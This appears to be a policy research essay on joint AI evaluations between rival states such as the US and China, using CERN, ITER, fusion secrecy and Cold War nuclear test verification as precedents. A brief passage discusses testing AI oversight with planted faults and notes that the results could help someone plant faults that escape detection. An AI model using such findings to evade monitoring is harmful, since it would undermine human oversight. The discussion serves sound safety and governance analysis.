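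Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a new dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). In September, officials proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Trump and Xi approved both at a summit in Washington later that month. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

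During a joint experiment, officials could use such a channel to explain an accidental intrusion by an AI agent. The channel itself would not help either government learn how AI will develop, because it carries news of past incidents.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent predicted that the US and China would exchange testing practices. This would come closer to a joint evaluation, although the governments would be sharing practices rather than running a test together. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". If the governments adopted similar methods, each could better interpret any results that the other chose to share.

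Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

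The limited military agreement did not require the two governments to share a forecast, because a machine that starts a war by mistake would harm both of them whether takeoff is fast or slow. Agreeing on how quickly to develop AI is much harder, because the right speed depends on what each side expects to gain from being ahead. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump as saying after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI, or super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI). *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times) reports that the US further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit.

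### Has any test settled a dispute between rivals?

The efforts so far meet the four conditions of a joint experiment to very different degrees.

| Effort | Rivals on both sides? | Agreed question and meaning of answers | Shared design and scoring | Shared observation | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network exercises, 2025 | No US or Chinese participation | Agreed questions, but no dispute to settle | Yes | Partly, through shared transcripts and scoring | Low where testers used open models |
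| OpenAI–Anthropic plan, 2026 | Yes | No trajectory question | No, each would test the other's models | No | Limited to commercial models, with no data kept |
| OpenAI's outside evaluators, 2026 | No | Set for each assessment | Between OpenAI and each evaluator | Evaluators only | High access, so strict confidentiality |
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | Yes | None announced | No joint test announced | No | Low, if they exchange only testing methods |

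The participants in the Network's exercises had no serious dispute to settle, and the two governments that do have one have never run a test together. The record therefore contains no failed joint experiment between rival states. It is better evidence that such states have been unwilling to start one, or have not seen the need, than that joint evaluation works only among friends.

The 2025 joint test by OpenAI and Anthropic is a partial exception, since the two competitors learned something about each other's models. It covered only the models' current behaviour, which is easier to test than the future course of AI. Results about current behaviour also give neither company much reason to abandon its strategy.

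The claim that the Network has improved testing relies largely on its members' own accounts. The members have found practical faults that a single institute might have missed, but the claim would be more convincing if several institutes tested the same model separately and their scores came closer together from one exercise to the next.

A debate within the United States shows why accurate scores may not be enough. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet many Americans still describe China as catching up or even winning. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Some suspect that benchmarks miss a Chinese advantage. Those evaluations were not joint, and a test that China helped to design might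 reduce that suspicion, but it would not establish how large a lead Americans need before slowing down.

The United States and China could start with a test that involves almost no spillover. Each would give the same open-weight models the same 400 tasks and score the results separately. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China is promoting its open-source AI abroad, so the test could include models from both countries. If a model passed about half the tasks, chance alone would rarely make the two scores differ by more than about 7 percentage points. A larger gap would suggest a difference in method, which the two teams could look for by comparing transcripts. They would learn nothing about takeoff, but they would find out whether they can measure the same thing before either has to reveal a secret or accept an unwelcome answer.

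## What do CERN and ITER show about joint research?

Two teams could compare their scores on open models without founding an institution, but experiments on frontier models might need a shared facility that lasts for years. Governments have run such facilities in other sciences. CERN, founded in 1954, studies particle physics near Geneva, and some people want a "CERN for AI". ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is the closer precedent for a project between rivals because its members include the United States, China and Russia.

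### States that could not compete alone

Twelve European states met in Paris in July 1953 to approve the convention that created CERN. They included France, Italy and West Germany, which had been at war less than a decade earlier, and Yugoslavia, a communist state outside the Soviet bloc (Overheid.nl, 1953). The United States and the Soviet Union, the leading powers in nuclear research, were not among them. Hoos and Irgens, who want a similar institution for European AI, explain that scientists were leaving Europe for America and that no European state could match either superpower on its own. CERN helped its members compete with the superpowers, so it resembles the plans for a European AI laboratory more than it resembles a joint experiment between the United States and China.

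CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) says the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". CERN must also publish its results or make them generally available. This reinforces the ban, because a state gains little from doing weapons research where the results will be made public. But members may withhold any information if they think sharing it would harm their security. Britain, which had tested a nuclear weapon in 1952, could therefore join without opening its weapons programme.

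CERN's members contribute in proportion to their national income, averaged over three years. Each has one vote regardless of how much it pays, and a simple majority settles most questions, although budgets need two-thirds. Staff may not take instructions from any government. These rules work well when being outvoted does a state little harm, as when the council chooses which accelerator to build next. States A and B, which disagree about whether AI research will accelerate itself, would be unlikely to let a majority of smaller states choose the test, and each would want a veto over its design.

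### Physicists across the Iron Curtain

The Soviet Union and its allies founded their own international laboratory, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), at Dubna in 1956. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) notes that JINR has also declared that its results may serve only peaceful purposes. In 1967 CERN agreed to supply equipment for a new Soviet accelerator near Serpukhov, the most powerful in the world when it opened that year. In return, CERN's physicists could run experiments there.

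Both sides gained from this exchange and risked little, because no government's bargaining position depended on how particles scattered at high energy. The exchange is good evidence that rivals can share equipment and data across a hostile border, but no evidence that they would accept a finding that hurt one of them.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022. It let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024, which ended the participation of researchers from Russian institutes, but it kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR). Chatham House sees the suspension as a strength of CERN's governance because it protected the laboratory from the actions of one state. In a joint AI experiment, the power to exclude a party would be a weakness, because a state would hesitate to reveal anything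 valuable if its rival could shut it out before the result arrived, perhaps over a conflict unrelated to AI.

### How fusion research became public

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the Sun. ITER uses magnetic fusion, in which powerful magnets hold the fuel in place while it becomes a very hot, electrically charged gas called a plasma.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each began fusion research in secret, partly because a working reactor could have supplied neutrons for making bomb material. In 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov, who had travelled to Britain with Khrushchev, gave a lecture at Harwell, the British nuclear research centre, on his country's fusion work. The United States and Britain declassified most of their magnetic fusion research in time for a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1958, where all three countries presented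 their work.

By then the three programmes had found that fusion was much harder than they had hoped. Secrecy therefore held them back more, because it kept them from using one another's ideas, and it protected less, because no reactor was in sight. For AI, this suggests that the result of a joint experiment could affect whether further cooperation is possible. A and B would have less to hide from each other if they found that automated research stalls, and more if they found that it accelerates.

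The new openness soon helped to settle a technical dispute. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that their tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic device, had reached much higher temperatures than similar experiments elsewhere. Many Western physicists doubted the measurements. The Soviet team invited British scientists to Moscow, where they measured the plasma with their own laser equipment in 1969 and confirmed the claim. American laboratories then began building tokamaks too. The Soviet programme gained credibility but lost part of its lead, which it could accept because a better tokamak brought nobody close to a weapon or a product.

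According to ITER's own history, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed in 1973 that working together on fusion could also ease tensions between their countries. This led to INTOR, a looser international reactor project with a concept similar to ITER's. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev revived the idea at their Geneva summit in 1985, and the members signed the ITER agreement in 2006. During those 21 years, the United States left the project and later rejoined.

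This history limits what we can learn about AI from fusion. The leaders wanted something they could safely cooperate on, and fusion was suitable because it threatened neither of them. But A and B would be investigating the question that makes them rivals.

### Sharing the parts and the knowledge

Europe covers 45.6% of ITER's construction costs, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States cover about 9.1% each. The members contribute mostly in kind, by making parts of the reactor in their own factories. They must also license inventions from the project to one another, free of charge, for publicly funded fusion research. So each member other than Europe gets access to knowledge from the whole project for about a tenth of the construction cost.

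The largest difference between ITER and a joint AI experiment is that spillover is one of the main rewards for joining ITER, whereas a joint AI experiment has to limit it.

Contributions in kind also bind the members together. Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*, a Romanian news report, lists the parts that Russia supplies, including gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with electromagnetic waves, and a large magnet coil that shapes it. The other members cannot expel Russia under ITER's rules, although any member may leave. ITER (2026) reports that senior representatives of all seven members, including China, Russia and the United States, met in June 2026. ITER also signed a cooperation agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute that month, and Russia's science minister visited the site in July, according to Realtid's *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan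 ryska och europeiska forskare*.

Some Europeans object to this. European Pravda's *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере* (2026) summarises the Ukrainian energy analyst Olena Lapenko's argument that ITER gives Russia access to advanced technology, some with potential military uses. She cites CERN as proof that institutions can cut ties if they are willing to take political responsibility. But Russia was only an observer at CERN, which could let an agreement lapse, whereas it is a full member of ITER and makes parts that the reactor needs. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma for the EU, which now treats fusion as a strategic priority but still relies on Russian expertise.

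A and B might want a similar rule against expulsion, so that each could be sure of seeing the result. They would also need to decide in advance what happens to the data if one of them leaves.

### An answer in 2039

ITER resembles a joint experiment on a trajectory question. Nobody knows whether a reactor of its size will work as planned, and the members have agreed that success means producing ten times as much fusion power as is used to heat the plasma. They will wait a long time to find out. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the date for the first plasma slipped from 2016 to 2019, then to 2020 and 2025. In 2024 ITER replaced the whole schedule.

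| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First plasma, a brief low-energy test | 2025 | Dropped as a separate milestone |
| Start of research operation | None | 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Operation with deuterium–tritium fuel | 2035 | 2039 |
| End of the project | 2042 | 2059 |

The new schedule is somewhat better than the dates suggest. The first plasma planned for 2025 would have had little scientific value, as ITER (2024) explains, while the reactor will be more complete in 2034 and will start with 27 months of substantial research. Nuclear Engineering International gives a less flattering reason for dropping the 2025 test: ITER would have had to run a machine with known defects.

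In slides about the project, Becoulet attributes the delays to late deliveries, poor quality, problems with the regulator, the pandemic and unrealistic plans. A national project could have had any of these problems, but when members on three continents make parts that must fit together precisely, one late or faulty delivery can hold up everyone else. A and B could avoid much of this trouble by using standard computers and giving each side tasks it can finish without the other.

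ITER's builders estimated its cost at about €15 billion in 2010. The 2024 plan alone added €5 billion, according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. An exact total is hard to give because each member pays its own factories at its own prices. The EU has committed €5.61 billion for 2021–27. Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* reports that EU auditors warn that the European agency responsible for this money has not kept track of the risks from the new schedule.

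ITER's immediate problem is income. In November 2025, ITER (2025) reported that it was slightly ahead of its new schedule and had spent less than planned. Yet on 1 July 2026 its director-general told staff to expect a shortfall of about €170 million a year, roughly 20% of income, and the loss of 6–8% of posts. ITER will also postpone work on about twenty systems, mostly ones that should not delay the start of research in 2034. These details come from *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a letter from Renouveau & Démocratie, a staff union that opposes the cuts. The union takes the figures from messages that ITER's management sent to all staff.

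ITER (2026) had issued a press release on 26 June, the day its council ordered the cuts, that praised "strong project execution" and left out both the cuts and the shortfall. The member governments knew about them because their delegates were at the meeting, but the public did not. A joint AI experiment would also have to persuade legislators and voters who were not present, so A and B should agree beforehand that each may publish bad news without the other's approval.

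Others may answer ITER's question first. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is building a smaller tokamak that it expects to produce more energy than it consumes, according to POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy*. The company uses a new type of magnet, but its choice of a tokamak rests on decades of research in many countries. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026) counts 66 private fusion projects worldwide, including 35 in the United States and 7 in China. The open research that led to ITER has also helped companies to race. If A and B published a method for speeding up AI research, they could expect it to help companies race too, and much sooner than fusion research did.

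### Fusion by laser

The two main approaches to fusion are magnetic confinement and inertial confinement. In inertial confinement, lasers or other sources of energy compress and heat a very small capsule of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart. Both approaches could lead to power stations, but inertial fusion is much closer to weapons research. In a hydrogen bomb, radiation from a fission explosion compresses the fusion fuel, and some laser experiments create similar conditions on a tiny scale. These experiments help weapons scientists check their computer models without exploding a bomb.

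Governments therefore kept much of inertial fusion secret long after 1958. The United States declassified a large part of it in the early 1990s but kept some weapons-related designs and computer models secret. Its main laser facility, the National Ignition Facility in California, is part of the programme that maintains American nuclear weapons. In 2022 it achieved ignition, releasing more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. China, Russia and France have their own large laser programmes, also linked to weapons research. The United States has shared some of this work with Britain and France, its nuclear-armed allies, but the United States, Russia and China have no joint inertial fusion project comparable to ITER.

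This is about as close to a controlled comparison as historical cases get. Both approaches pursue the same source of energy, draw on much of the same physics and have been decades from commercial use. Rival countries share a reactor for the approach with little military value, but each built its own facilities for the other. Military secrecy may not be the only reason for the difference, however, because one rich country could pay for a giant laser, whereas ITER was expensive enough to make partners attractive.

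The United States and Britain opened their magnetic fusion programmes in 1958, when each could still afford to run its own experiments, so they cannot have done so merely to share costs. A better explanation is that they had come to expect less from fusion in the near term. They shared the research once they believed its military use was remote, so neither had to solve the problem of dual use, in which the same knowledge serves civilian and military purposes.

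The American government could also divide inertial fusion by topic, releasing some results and holding back others. A frontier model is harder to divide this way, because nobody can remove its ability to attack software while leaving its ability to defend software intact. A and B could more easily divide their experiments, for example by sharing tests on small models and keeping tests on their newest models private.

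### How frontier AI compares

CERN and ITER seem to have benefited from four conditions that don't hold for frontier model development. Their research had little military value, its commercial payoff was distant, no member wanted to bear the full cost alone, and progress was slow enough for diplomacy to keep up.

Both governments want AI for their armed forces, and the payoff isn't distant, since companies already sell the models they build. Fusion suggests that when a payoff comes closer, governments stay in the joint project but put more effort into projects that could give their own industries an advantage. All seven members remain in ITER, but private investment in fusion has reached about €13 billion, more than 85% of it in the United States and China, according to the European Fusion Association's *Europäische Fusionsindustrie stärkt gemeinsame Stimme*. The US Department of Energy's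 *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request* proposed less money for ITER and more for other priorities while the government reassessed ITER's place in American strategy. dpa-AFX's *European Commission Presents EU Path To Accelerate Development Of Fusion Energy* reports that the EU plans two new pilot facilities for the early 2030s, one magnetic and one inertial, which interested member states would run with industry.

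The leading AI developers have little financial reason to seek partners. The most expensive training run of 2028 is projected to cost $6.6 billion, which is of the same order as the latest increase in ITER's cost. Several companies might be able to pay for such a run without government help.

The most obvious mismatch is speed, though a joint AI laboratory should be quicker to set up than ITER was. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose sharply within six months, while ITER took 21 years to get from a summit to a treaty. But an AI laboratory would not have to build a unique machine, and Chatham House points out that developers can add standard chips to a data centre far more quickly than physicists can build an accelerator. Friendly governments also organised their joint exercises within months. The pace would probably depend more on negotiation between rivals than on construction.

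The four conditions are uncertain because they come from only two projects, both of which survived. A proper test would also examine projects that governments discussed and abandoned. Cost explains why states share a machine they want to use, but not why rivals would run a test together. Unlike CERN's members, A and B would need a joint laboratory because each suspects the other of lying about its findings, even if each could easily afford to do the research alone.

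### Does safety research fit better?

Joint research on AI safety, which Ho and colleagues propose, would avoid some of these problems. The test with planted faults, for example, would be useful to both states, because an AI system that escapes its developer's control could harm either. Its result would not itself be a product. The examiners could use older models and repeat the test on each new generation, so the work would still be useful after a slow start.

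The fit is still imperfect because safety methods have some commercial and military value, though probably less than the training methods for a stronger model. Customers pay for reliable models, so a company may keep a good oversight method secret. Armies also want AI agents that follow orders, and a test that reveals which faults escape detection would help anyone who wanted to plant such a fault.

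The contest to speed up AI research is a harder case, because the winning teams' methods would have obvious commercial value. In the fusion comparison, the contest is closer to inertial fusion, and the planted-fault test is closer to magnetic fusion.

CERN's convention lets members choose which research programmes to join, which could help with this difference. A and B could begin with a programme on oversight and add one on automated research only after the first had run without a serious leak. They could also keep CERN's right to withhold information on security grounds, but it would cause them more problems than it causes physicists. Either state could use that right to keep its strongest model out of the test, and its rival would then have to guess whether a result from weaker models still applied.

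## When have rival states run a test together to settle a dispute?

Rival powers probably came closest to a joint experiment in 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. They worked together because each doubted the other's claims, whereas the members of CERN and ITER did so to share the cost of machines they all wanted.

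### A limit that neither side could check

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, forbids underground weapons tests larger than 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union said they would observe the limit from 1976, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Seismometers around the world easily detect an explosion of that size, so the dispute was about how large the Soviet explosions were.

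Seismologists measured the magnitude M of the waves from an explosion and then worked out the yield q from

M = A + B log q + bias.

As van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification*, the United States had derived A and B from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep under both sites weakens the waves. The Soviet sites lie on cooler rock, so the same bomb produces stronger waves there, and the bias term has to correct for this. The error could be large. When the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons.

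In 1977 a US Air Force panel accepted that its estimates of the yields of Soviet tests should be lowered, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating them. If Soviet rock doubled a bomb's apparent yield, half the correction would still leave the estimate too high by a factor of √2, because magnitude is logarithmic. A test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would then look like 212. For most of the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Ifft, one of the treaty's negotiators, recalls that British seismologists had lower estimates, which the Americans eventually accepted as more accurate. He says he still doesn't know whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit.

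The estimates also had a random error of about a factor of two, so 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining Z independent kinds of seismic measurement reduces that factor to 2^(1/√Z), or about 1.5 for three kinds. But more measurements from abroad would not remove the bias, so the Americans needed Soviet explosions of known yield. The two governments had agreed in 1974 to exchange such data, but only once they ratified the treaty, and senators were reluctant to ratify it because the estimates were uncertain.

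Ronald Reagan's administration wanted to use a different method called CORRTEX. Inspectors lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. But misjudging the distance between the bomb and the cable by one metre could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons, so inspectors needed close access to a secret site. The Soviet Union preferred seismology, which did not require foreigners at the site. The US Congress had its own advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment study the dispute. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Office concluded in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that CORRTEX would be no significant improvement on well-calibrated seismology.

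### Two explosions, two sets of instruments

Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. Their solution was to try the rival methods on real explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

The preparations themselves produced the calibration data that seismologists had lacked since 1974. In June 1988 each side gave the other the yields of five past explosions and details of the local geology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. An American official said that his government had never seen Soviet yields before.

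On 17 August 1988 the United States exploded a bomb called Kearsarge about 600 metres under the Nevada desert, while Soviet scientists watched from the control room. The Soviet Union exploded one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September, with Americans present. Each side was to use both methods and share the data. The American test cost about $25 million.

Each side had to protect the design of its bomb and its test site. Fences surrounded the cables that linked the Soviet instruments to the American bomb, and signs warned that guards could use deadly force. A 105-page agreement set the rules and let each host search its visitors' belongings. In July, Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates that three Americans had packed. Washington called the incident a misunderstanding but did not send the three back, and the experiment went ahead. Both delegations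 included intelligence agents, according to the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004).

The host also risked embarrassment. Siegfried Hecker, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, worried that the Kearsarge test would fizzle in front of seven leading Soviet scientists and make the American deterrent look unreliable, as he recalls in Discover's *Testing nuclear weapons is more important than ever*.

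### What the explosions settled

The results from Nevada were awkward for the Americans. Van der Vink and Paine cite press reports that CORRTEX measured Kearsarge at 155 to 163 kilotons, a yield that would have broken the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The chief American negotiator insisted that the explosion was clearly below the limit.

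The two measurements are compatible, because an instrument accurate to within a factor of 1.3 could read as high as 182 kilotons if the true yield was 140. But one explosion at each site could not show which method was more accurate in general, and both governments already had a preference before the experiment. Reagan said in a statement that day (Reagan Library, 1988) that he hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX.

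The negotiators accepted both methods. Under the protocol they completed in 1990, either state may use CORRTEX, seismometers or both to measure any of the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and may inspect the site for tests above 35. If a state conducts few large tests in a year, its rival may still use CORRTEX on some of the largest, which keeps the inspectors in practice. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it entered into force that December.

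The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) calls the data from the experiment key to this outcome. Van der Vink and Paine are more sceptical, arguing that American officials who opposed a complete test ban exaggerated the weaknesses of seismology to delay one. CORRTEX suited this purpose because inspectors have to drill a hole for it before the test, so it can't detect a secret one. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that sued for the release of the Soviet data, so he was hardly neutral. But he and van der Vink quote a former Pentagon official who described the same strategy approvingly soon after leaving his post.

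Both accounts may be right. The administration had spent years demanding better verification, and the experiment gave it a way to support the treaty, whether or not its doubts had been sincere. By then, the treaty also required both states to give up less, because they had tested large warheads before the limit took effect and more accurate missiles had made high yields less important. The Soviet Union conducted its last test seven weeks before the treaty entered into force, so the Americans never used their new right to measure Soviet tests.

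The public benefited less than the two governments. The United States refused to release the yields of the Soviet explosions, although a Soviet minister had reportedly said it could. So outside seismologists could not use those yields to check the official claims, but they obtained the yields of four other Soviet explosions from a Soviet journal. Measurements in Norway of one type of seismic wave matched all four to within 30%, the accuracy the Reagan administration claimed for CORRTEX.

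Disputes about testing have since moved to much smaller explosions. In a paper for the Arms Control Association, Kimball (2025) proposes technical talks among the five recognised nuclear powers about possible tests with very low yields. Methods that accurately measure explosions of 150 kilotons may be of little use for tests that small.

### An agreement that new data reopened

East and West had reached a scientific agreement on nuclear testing thirty years earlier, and much faster. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes the conference of experts that met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a single delegation, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent their own. The experts had to decide whether a network of monitoring stations could detect violations of a complete test ban.

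They agreed that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, and on 31 October diplomats began to negotiate a ban. But according to Physics Today, the experts had seismic measurements from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. In the formula above, A and B are unknown at first, and a single explosion cannot determine both. The experts therefore had little data to support their forecast for larger and smaller explosions.

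The United States held more underground tests in October 1958, just before the negotiations began, including two with yields of 5 and 22 kilotons. American analysts concluded that the Geneva findings on underground tests needed substantial revision, and the White House announced this on 5 January 1959, less than five months after the experts had finished. James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

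There is no sign that the experts had been dishonest. They had agreed on an interpretation of existing data, and the United States then produced better data in its own tests, which the Soviet Union had not observed. The Soviets had reason to be suspicious, since the revision supported American demands for stricter controls.

A second problem emerged soon afterwards, when the American physicist Albert Latter calculated that a state could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Frank Press, a seismologist in the US delegation, wrote in Engineering and Science that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, was responsible for both the greatest improvement in detection and the greatest setback. Its researchers had shown how the network could monitor explosions as small as about 5 kilotons, rather than 20, and also how to hide explosions in cavities.

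The U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* recommends improvements to the network, but its calculations leave out such concealment. It also warns that the data still came from only a few explosions.

In 1963 the two sides and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Ifft attributes the exclusion of underground tests to Khrushchev's resistance to on-site inspections. The seismic problem made that resistance matter more, because more inspections are needed when a network can identify less from a distance.

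### Scientists who did not wait for their governments

In May 1986, while the American and Soviet governments were still arguing about seismology, the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to monitor each other's test sites. They wanted to show that stations inside the Soviet Union could support a test ban. By early July, about six weeks after the agreement, American seismologists were installing instruments near Semipalatinsk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

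The Soviet government was the side with secrets to protect, because the stations would stand close to its main test site. The stations recorded ground movements, which reveal little about how a bomb works. The Soviet Union had also suspended its nuclear tests, so the Americans had no explosions to measure at first. The scientists measured background noise and later set off conventional explosives. They said they could detect these explosions, distinguish them from earthquakes and measure them from hundreds of miles away.

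American policy changed slowly. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 government stations in the Soviet Union, but the White House rejected them, even as it complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. A consortium of American universities, the US Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy began a larger joint programme in 1988. In a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko credit it with getting stalled negotiations moving. Its influence is hard to separate from that of Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985 and was much more open to foreign inspectors than his predecessors. But the project showed that the Soviet Union would accept foreign instruments near a test site, two years before the explosions of 1988.

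The same two organisations ran another experiment on the Black Sea on 5 July 1989. *Measurements of Radiation from a Soviet Warhead* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990) explains that disagreement over nuclear cruise missiles on ships was holding up START, a treaty to reduce strategic weapons. The question was whether inspectors could tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one without learning how the warhead worked.

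The Soviet Navy provided the cruiser *Slava*, carrying one nuclear missile. American scientists placed a detector on the missile's launcher, about 70 centimetres from the warhead's centre, and measured its gamma rays for 20 minutes. They identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and estimated that they could probably have done so from 4 metres away. They found that the measurement did not reveal the warhead's detailed design. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (2009) report that the Soviet Navy also detected the warhead, using a neutron detector on a helicopter.

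The test was not blind, because the hosts had told the scientists which launcher held the missile. American officials objected that a navy could shield its warheads, keep them below deck or leave them ashore until after an inspection. They were also unwilling to abandon the US Navy's policy of never saying which of its ships carried nuclear weapons. The experiment had resolved a technical objection, but a different one decided policy. When the two governments signed START in 1991, they exchanged declarations about these missiles but did not agree to inspect ships for them.

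Some of the scientists also had opponents at home. Frank von Hippel, who led the American group that had studied warhead detection, wanted to disprove his own government's claim that nobody could verify the dismantling of warheads. Disagreements among Soviet scientists may have influenced the Soviet side. A joint test can therefore be useful even if the rival government already accepts the result, because it gives one side of a domestic argument better evidence.

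### A rehearsal between friends

In 2007, Britain and Norway began studying whether inspectors can confirm that a state has dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning how to build one. The question still has no agreed answer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to share that knowledge with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. Hoibraten (2011) describes the project as the first of its kind between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state.

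The United Kingdom and Norway swapped roles in exercises held in December 2008 and June 2009. Norway built a mock dismantlement facility and played a nuclear state, while British inspectors played visitors from a country without nuclear weapons. They followed a single imaginary warhead, so an error could not reveal a real design. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reports that they also carried out the first field test of two jointly built information barriers, devices that give inspectors an agreed answer while hiding the underlying data.

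The project produced equipment and procedures that other governments could study, but it did not lead any state to dismantle a warhead under inspection. Britain and Norway are allies, so the project also could not show whether rivals would trust such a device. According to NTI, a nuclear security organisation, a later partnership with more than 25 countries concluded that multinational verification would be possible but difficult.

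| Case | Question | Main secrets | Protection | Effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Could a network detect violations of a test ban? | Each side's test data | Each side chose what to disclose | Started negotiations, but new data weakened the agreement |
| Seismic stations, 1986 | Could stations inside the Soviet Union support a test ban? | Soviet test site | Instruments outside the site | Helped to make such stations acceptable |
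| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | How accurately could each method measure yield? | Bomb designs and test sites | Fences, searches and a detailed agreement | Helped to bring the 1974 treaty into force |
| Black Sea, 1989 | Could inspectors identify a warhead on a ship? | Warhead design | Limited measurements | Little direct effect |
| UK–Norway, from 2007 | Could inspectors confirm dismantlement? | Warhead design | Imaginary warhead and information barriers | No inspected dismantlement, but useful for later research |

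### What carries over to AI

The 1988 and 1989 experiments measured weapons that already existed. The United States had built Kearsarge, so it had other evidence of the yield when CORRTEX gave a reading above the limit. The host of such a test can check a rival's method against an answer it already knows.

Suppose that AI developers A and B each test what the other's models can do to estimate how much computing power was used to train them. Each could reveal the true figure for five old models, much as the two governments exchanged data on five old explosions. If the estimates were on average twice the true figures, A and B would halve their later estimates. If each estimate also had an independent random error of a factor of two, the average of five would have an error of a factor of about 1.4.

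But rock hardly changes, while training methods improve every year. If algorithmic efficiency triples annually, an estimate based on last year's models will be three times too high. A and B would have to exchange new data regularly, and each exchange would reveal something about newer models.

A and B could use a calibrated method to help enforce a limit on training, but not to find out whether automated research accelerates itself. They have no known answer to that question to check a test against. The 1958 conference is a closer parallel, because the experts had to predict how well an unbuilt network would work. Their agreement weakened as soon as better data arrived. One case doesn't prove that joint forecasts are fragile, but A and B would also be extrapolating from a few early results. They could agree in advance which new results would reopen a finding, and produce new results together.

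The treaty's history also differs from the dispute between X and Y. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the 150-kiloton limit 14 years before they tested ways of checking it, so the experiment helped them complete a bargain they had already made. The readings from Nevada and Semipalatinsk were unlikely to change which country was stronger. X and Y have no bargain yet, and a test of takeoff speed could change what each of them demands.

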